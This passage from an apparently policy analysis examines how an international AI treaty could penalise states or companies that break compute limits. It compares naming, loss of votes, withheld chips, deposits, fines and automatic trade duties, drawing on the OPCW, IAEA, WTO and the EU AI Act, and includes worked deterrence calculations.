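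The draft therefore relies on protective actions by individual governments against the United States or China. A country with "credible evidence" of a violation could act without the Executive Council's permission, if its measures were necessary and proportionate. It should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards, but the United States and China could each block criticism of their own actions.

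Other proposals give an institution a larger role in imposing penalties. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes compulsory repairs and closer monitoring after a first violation. Under its scheme, "sustained non-compliance would trigger certification suspension", which would restrict the violator's links with infrastructure covered by the scheme. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences that chips would need to keep running, making chips deactivate themselves, or restricting trade. Whoever controlled the licences could impose the first two penalties directly.

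*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency that would inspect and report as an independent auditor. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that export the most advanced chips would restrict "non-participating states' access" to them. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose something similar for countries that don't make advanced chips, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Countries such as India, Japan and Brazil would let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies accepted safety tests and independent audits.

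### Penalties by the body or by its members

The main argument for letting the body act is that governments would otherwise judge cases in which they have an interest. Under the protective actions clause, each country decides whether its own evidence is credible, even when the target is a rival it already wants to weaken. If the United States mistook an ordinary Chinese data centre for a secret superintelligence project and attacked it, China would be unlikely to accept that its promise not to retaliate applied. A joint decision based on shared evidence would reduce the risk of such mistakes. It would also protect smaller countries, whose governments might not dare to penalise a large trading partner alone.

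Governments can penalise a violator faster than a treaty body can. The OPCW needed four years to suspend Syria, whereas a thousand Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in a little over three weeks at half their rated speed. Scher and colleagues set deadlines in hours and days in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling, but concede that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions". Governments also control what a violator would mind losing, including export licences and access to markets.

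In practice, the two routes can be hard to separate. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Israel had surely planned its attack before the vote, so the finding probably didn't cause it. But the sequence shows why some governments fear that an official finding could be used as a pretext for force.

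It also weakens the claim in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that nuclear enforcement is collective and no state acts alone. Powerful governments sometimes bypass the collective procedure when they think it is too slow or too weak. An AI treaty body with no penalties of its own would give them another reason to do so.

### Finding the violator

Chemical attacks are usually easy to detect because people fall ill, but it is hard to establish who carried them out. For the attacks on Ltamenah, that took three years. Illegal AI training would probably be harder to detect but easier to attribute. It injures nobody while it is under way, so inspectors may never learn of it. If they do find the data centre, they could use its address, ownership and electricity bills to identify who is responsible.

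How easily they find it depends on its size. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Those 16 chips would need two years at full speed to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations, so a violator would want many more. But the thousand chips in the earlier calculation would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, might draw no more than a megawatt or two, and would fit inside an ordinary industrial building. A violator who stayed just above the legal limit could be far harder to spot than one building a giant data centre.

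*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines more than 20 ways to check compliance, grouped into six layers so that one can catch what another misses. It warns that some checks would not reveal large-scale AI work kept from the public, including unsafe research. Nuclear inspectors have had the same difficulty. According to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues would therefore protect informants, offer them asylum and treat retaliation against them as a violation in itself.

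A company may also use a data centre it doesn't own. On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. If a Chinese company trained a banned model on chips it rented in Malaysia, Malaysia would have jurisdiction over the chips and China over the company, and each government could blame the other.

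Even when the company and the chips are in the same country, its government may deny responsibility. Under the general rules of international law, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a private company's conduct normally doesn't count as the state's unless, for example, the state directed or controlled it. Syria's air force was part of the Syrian state, so investigators who identified the aircraft had also identified the responsible government. But an AI company could have trained the model without its government's knowledge or with its quiet approval, and the evidence inside the data centre might look the same either way.

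A treaty can avoid part of this problem by giving states a duty of their own. Scher and colleagues would require each country "to not permit" banned training within its jurisdiction, so the treaty body would not have to prove that the government had ordered the training. But a government could still reply that it had not permitted training it did not know about.

Either of two changes to the wording would deal with that defence. The treaty could make a country answerable for any banned training on its territory, whether or not its government knew. This rule is simple to apply, but a government that discovered a violation would have good reason to hide it. The treaty could instead let a country escape blame by promptly stopping the training and handing over the records, so that only a refusal would count as a violation by the state. The second rule seems better, because it rewards honesty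 and depends on what inspectors can observe rather than on what the government secretly knew. Scher and colleagues' proposal already requires a country that discovers a banned run to halt and report it, but doesn't say whether doing so clears the government.

### The possible costs compared

The table sets out who would have to impose each penalty and what could stop it.

| Cost | Who must act | Whether the violator can block it | What the violator loses |
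|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | The body's technical staff | Not if the staff can publish without a vote, though it can hide evidence | Reputation, and perhaps customers or partners |
| Loss of votes | The body's political organ | Yes, with a veto or enough allies | Its say over limits and inspections |
| Withheld chips or shared research | The suppliers, or the body if it controls the chips' licences | If it has a veto over the decision; it can also make its own chips | Computing power or knowledge |
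| Forfeited deposit | Whoever holds the deposit | Only if forfeiture needs a vote it can block | The money or equipment it deposited |
| Fine on a company | A regulator or court able to collect | The company can appeal, and its home government may refuse to help | Money |
| Duties that start automatically | All the other members | Only by finding enough votes to cancel them, or by stopping the finding that triggers them | Whatever the members agreed in advance to withhold |

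Naming is the only one of these costs that the body's staff could impose without anyone's cooperation, though they would need money to do the work. Scher and colleagues propose funding the whole organisation from its Executive Council members' dues, so the United States or China could leave it short of money by withholding theirs, just as missing American dues are now hampering the OPCW.

Being named might even benefit a violator. A company accused of secretly training an extremely capable model might attract investors, and a government might welcome news that it was ahead.

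A vote could matter much more in an AI treaty body than at the OPCW, because members would set the limits on training and perhaps approve individual projects. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each hold a veto over the Technical Body's decisions. Losing that veto would be a severe penalty, but neither country is likely to sign a treaty that lets the others remove it, and under the consensus rule neither could lose it without its own consent.

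### Withholding chips and research

The IAEA is the nearest working model. Under Article XII of its Statute, its 35-member Board of Governors can suspend nuclear assistance to a country that fails to correct a breach, and can ask for the return of materials and equipment. The Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting. The 19 votes against Iran in June 2025 were enough under that rule, but the OPCW's Council needs two-thirds of all its members, which on the IAEA's Board would be 24 votes.

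This penalty has not worked well for the Board. In June 1994 it suspended most technical assistance to North Korea, which had prevented inspectors from establishing how much plutonium it had produced. North Korea left the agency within days and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In 2007 the Board cut back aid projects in Iran, which went on enriching uranium. The assistance was worth far less to either government than its nuclear programme, and suspending the assistance gave North Korea one less reason to stay in the agency.

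Chips would be a more serious loss, because a country can't train advanced AI without them. But a treaty body would need the American and Taiwanese governments to stop the sales, since American companies design most of the leading AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. The United States already restricts China's access to the best chips, so threatening China with the same restriction would add little. The threat would matter only if China had first gained access to the chips by joining the treaty. Head Topics reported that Trump has suggested American companies could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. A treaty could offer such sales sooner and make them conditional on good behaviour.

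The body could act on its own if it controlled the chips after they were sold. Scher and colleagues describe a licensing system, which they do not include in their draft, in which new chips would carry locks and need approval from several countries to keep running. If a country left the treaty, the others could refuse to renew its licences and its chips would stop working. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres.

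Licences that expire have the advantage that a violator would lose them if other members did nothing. It would have to gather votes to get them renewed, whereas Syria's opponents had to gather votes to take away its rights. If renewal needed the consent of several countries, even a powerful member couldn't renew a licence on its own.

The risks are large, though. Hospitals and power companies increasingly rely on AI, so a shutdown could harm people who had nothing to do with the violation. A hostile government or a criminal group might steal the means of switching off a country's computers. A country that makes its own chips could leave out the locks, and China might well do so. Older chips have no locks, and Scher and colleagues warn that owners could refuse to update their chips' software. Building such a system and getting anyone to trust it would probably take years.

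Shared research is easier to withhold, since the body or its members can stop sending it. But they cannot take back what a country has already learned, and the countries closest to building dangerous AI would gain the least from others' research, so the penalty would fall mostly on countries that were unlikely to break the limit.

### Deposits and fines

A deposit avoids having to collect money from a country that refuses to pay. Each member would hand over a sum when it joined and lose it after a violation. A neutral bank or court would have to hold the money, with clear instructions on when a member forfeits it. If forfeiture required a vote by the members, a violator with enough allies could still keep its money.

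Scher and colleagues mention that countries could deposit equipment instead of cash, by placing important AI infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew from the treaty. The infrastructure would be worth more to an AI power than any sum it was likely to deposit. But the host government would have to seize it, perhaps from a much stronger neighbour. Chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear, so countries would have to keep topping up the deposit.

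The European Commission can already fine providers of general-purpose AI models under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, a power it has had since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information and refusing to let the Commission evaluate a model. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

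The company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, but the American or Chinese government has no vote on it, which is the EU model's great strength compared with the OPCW. Nicolas Moës, who heads the think tank The Future Society, says in El Cronista that strict rules in one market can also affect others, because training an advanced model costs so much that companies are likely to build one version for all markets that satisfies the strictest regulator.

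A treaty body could not easily copy this, because the Commission's power depends on a market of about 450 million people and on courts that can enforce its decisions. The Commission has little power over a company that never sells in Europe, and the AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a hidden military project would fall outside it. Each member of an AI treaty would have to pass a law requiring its courts to collect the body's fines. The violator's home government could refuse, although other members might seize the company's assets on their own territory.

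Fines would suit violations by companies whose governments want to comply. Those governments might prefer to impose the penalties themselves, and Scher and colleagues would require them to have laws for doing so, at least against banned research.

### Duties that start automatically

The World Trade Organization (WTO) avoids the kind of vote that weakens other bodies. It imposes no penalties itself. If one member wins a case against another and the loser doesn't comply in time, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. The WTO grants permission unless every member, including the one that asked, agrees to refuse it, so the loser and its allies can't block it.

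In 2019 this procedure allowed the United States to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods and services a year in a dispute over subsidies to Airbus. But the right to retaliate is less useful to a small country. In a dispute over online gambling, a WTO arbitrator in 2007 allowed Antigua and Barbuda to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, which was too small a sum to make the United States change its laws. The WTO also limits retaliation to the harm suffered, so a violator who expects to escape detection some of the time can still expect to gain.

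The United States has exposed a weakness in this process by blocking the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A member that loses a case can lodge an appeal that nobody will hear, which stops the case before it reaches the automatic step. An AI treaty would have to protect every earlier stage as well, including the appointment of inspectors and the budget.

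Regroup Playbook recommends civil aviation as a model for AI. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs civil aviation, imposes another kind of automatic duty. Under Article 87, members must close their airspace to an airline once the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization has decided that the airline is defying a final ruling. The organisation has no aircraft or border guards, so it relies on its members to enforce the ban.

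An AI treaty could adopt a similar rule for chips. If the technical staff concluded that a country had refused to stop a banned run, every other member would have to halt chip exports to it after 14 days, unless two-thirds of the members voted to cancel the halt. The OPCW has small precedents, such as the automatic loss of voting rights for members in arrears and the Council's advance commitment to recommend action against Syria, but neither required other members to do anything.

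India's objection to giving the OPCW's Director-General unchecked powers would be much stronger here, because a mistaken finding by technical staff could stop billions of dollars of trade. An independent court or panel should review the finding quickly, before the exports stop. Governments might also ignore the duty to stop exports if obeying it meant angering China or the United States. China has already threatened countermeasures over the November chip rules. An automatic duty can't force members to comply, but it makes it harder for them to ignore a violation, because inaction would itself breach the treaty.

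### Illustration: votes in a nine-member body

Suppose an AI treaty body has nine members and any penalty needs six votes. A violator with three allies can block every penalty, because only five members remain. The allies don't have to defend the violation openly, since abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

Barring the accused from voting would not help, because the body would still need six votes and have only five. Lowering the requirement to five would solve the problem. Requiring two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, would work if the three allies abstained, leaving five votes in favour and one against, but not if all three voted against.

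Having a penalty take effect unless six members vote to stop it would make a larger difference. The violator and its three allies, who could block any penalty under the first rule, would then be two votes short. This change would do little for the two-member council in the draft by Scher and colleagues, because one member would be the accused and the other could impose a penalty alone. Neither country would be likely to accept that.

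### Illustration: how large a penalty has to be

The probabilities here are also invented. Suppose inspectors have an 0.8 chance of detecting a violation. If they detect it, they have an 0.7 chance of establishing who was responsible. If they do, the members have an 0.5 chance of voting for a penalty. The chance that a violation leads to a penalty is therefore

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28, or 28 per cent.

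A risk-neutral violator, which cares only about its average gain or loss, will break the rules if the benefit exceeds 28 per cent of the penalty. To deter it, the penalty must be more than about 3.6 times the benefit (1 ÷ 0.28). A $30 billion penalty would therefore be too small to deter a violation worth $10 billion.

In this example, replacing the vote with an automatic penalty would help most, because the vote is the least reliable step. The required penalty would fall to about 1.8 times the benefit, compared with about 2.9 times if detection were certain and 2.5 times if attribution were certain. For AI, the weak step might well be detection. If the chances were 0.5 for detection, 0.9 for attribution and 0.5 for the vote, the penalty would have to exceed about 4.4 times the benefit.

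Existing fines look small compared with these figures. If a company that broke the rules had a 28 per cent chance of being punished, a maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would deter it only from violations that gained it less than 0.84 per cent of turnover. An AI company might expect to gain far more than that from a model that beat all its rivals.

So far, the violator in the example keeps its benefit even when caught. If the body could also take that benefit away, for instance by stopping the training before it finished, the additional penalty would need to be only about 2.6 times the benefit. Speed therefore matters as much as severity, because once the training is complete, the company can copy the model onto other computers within hours, and inspectors may never find every copy.

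Real governments are not risk-neutral, and some would avoid even a small chance of a severe penalty. Others might accept almost any penalty if they thought superintelligence would give them a permanent lead over their rivals. For those governments, no fine or loss of voting rights could be 3.6 times the benefit they expected, so only stopping the project would work.
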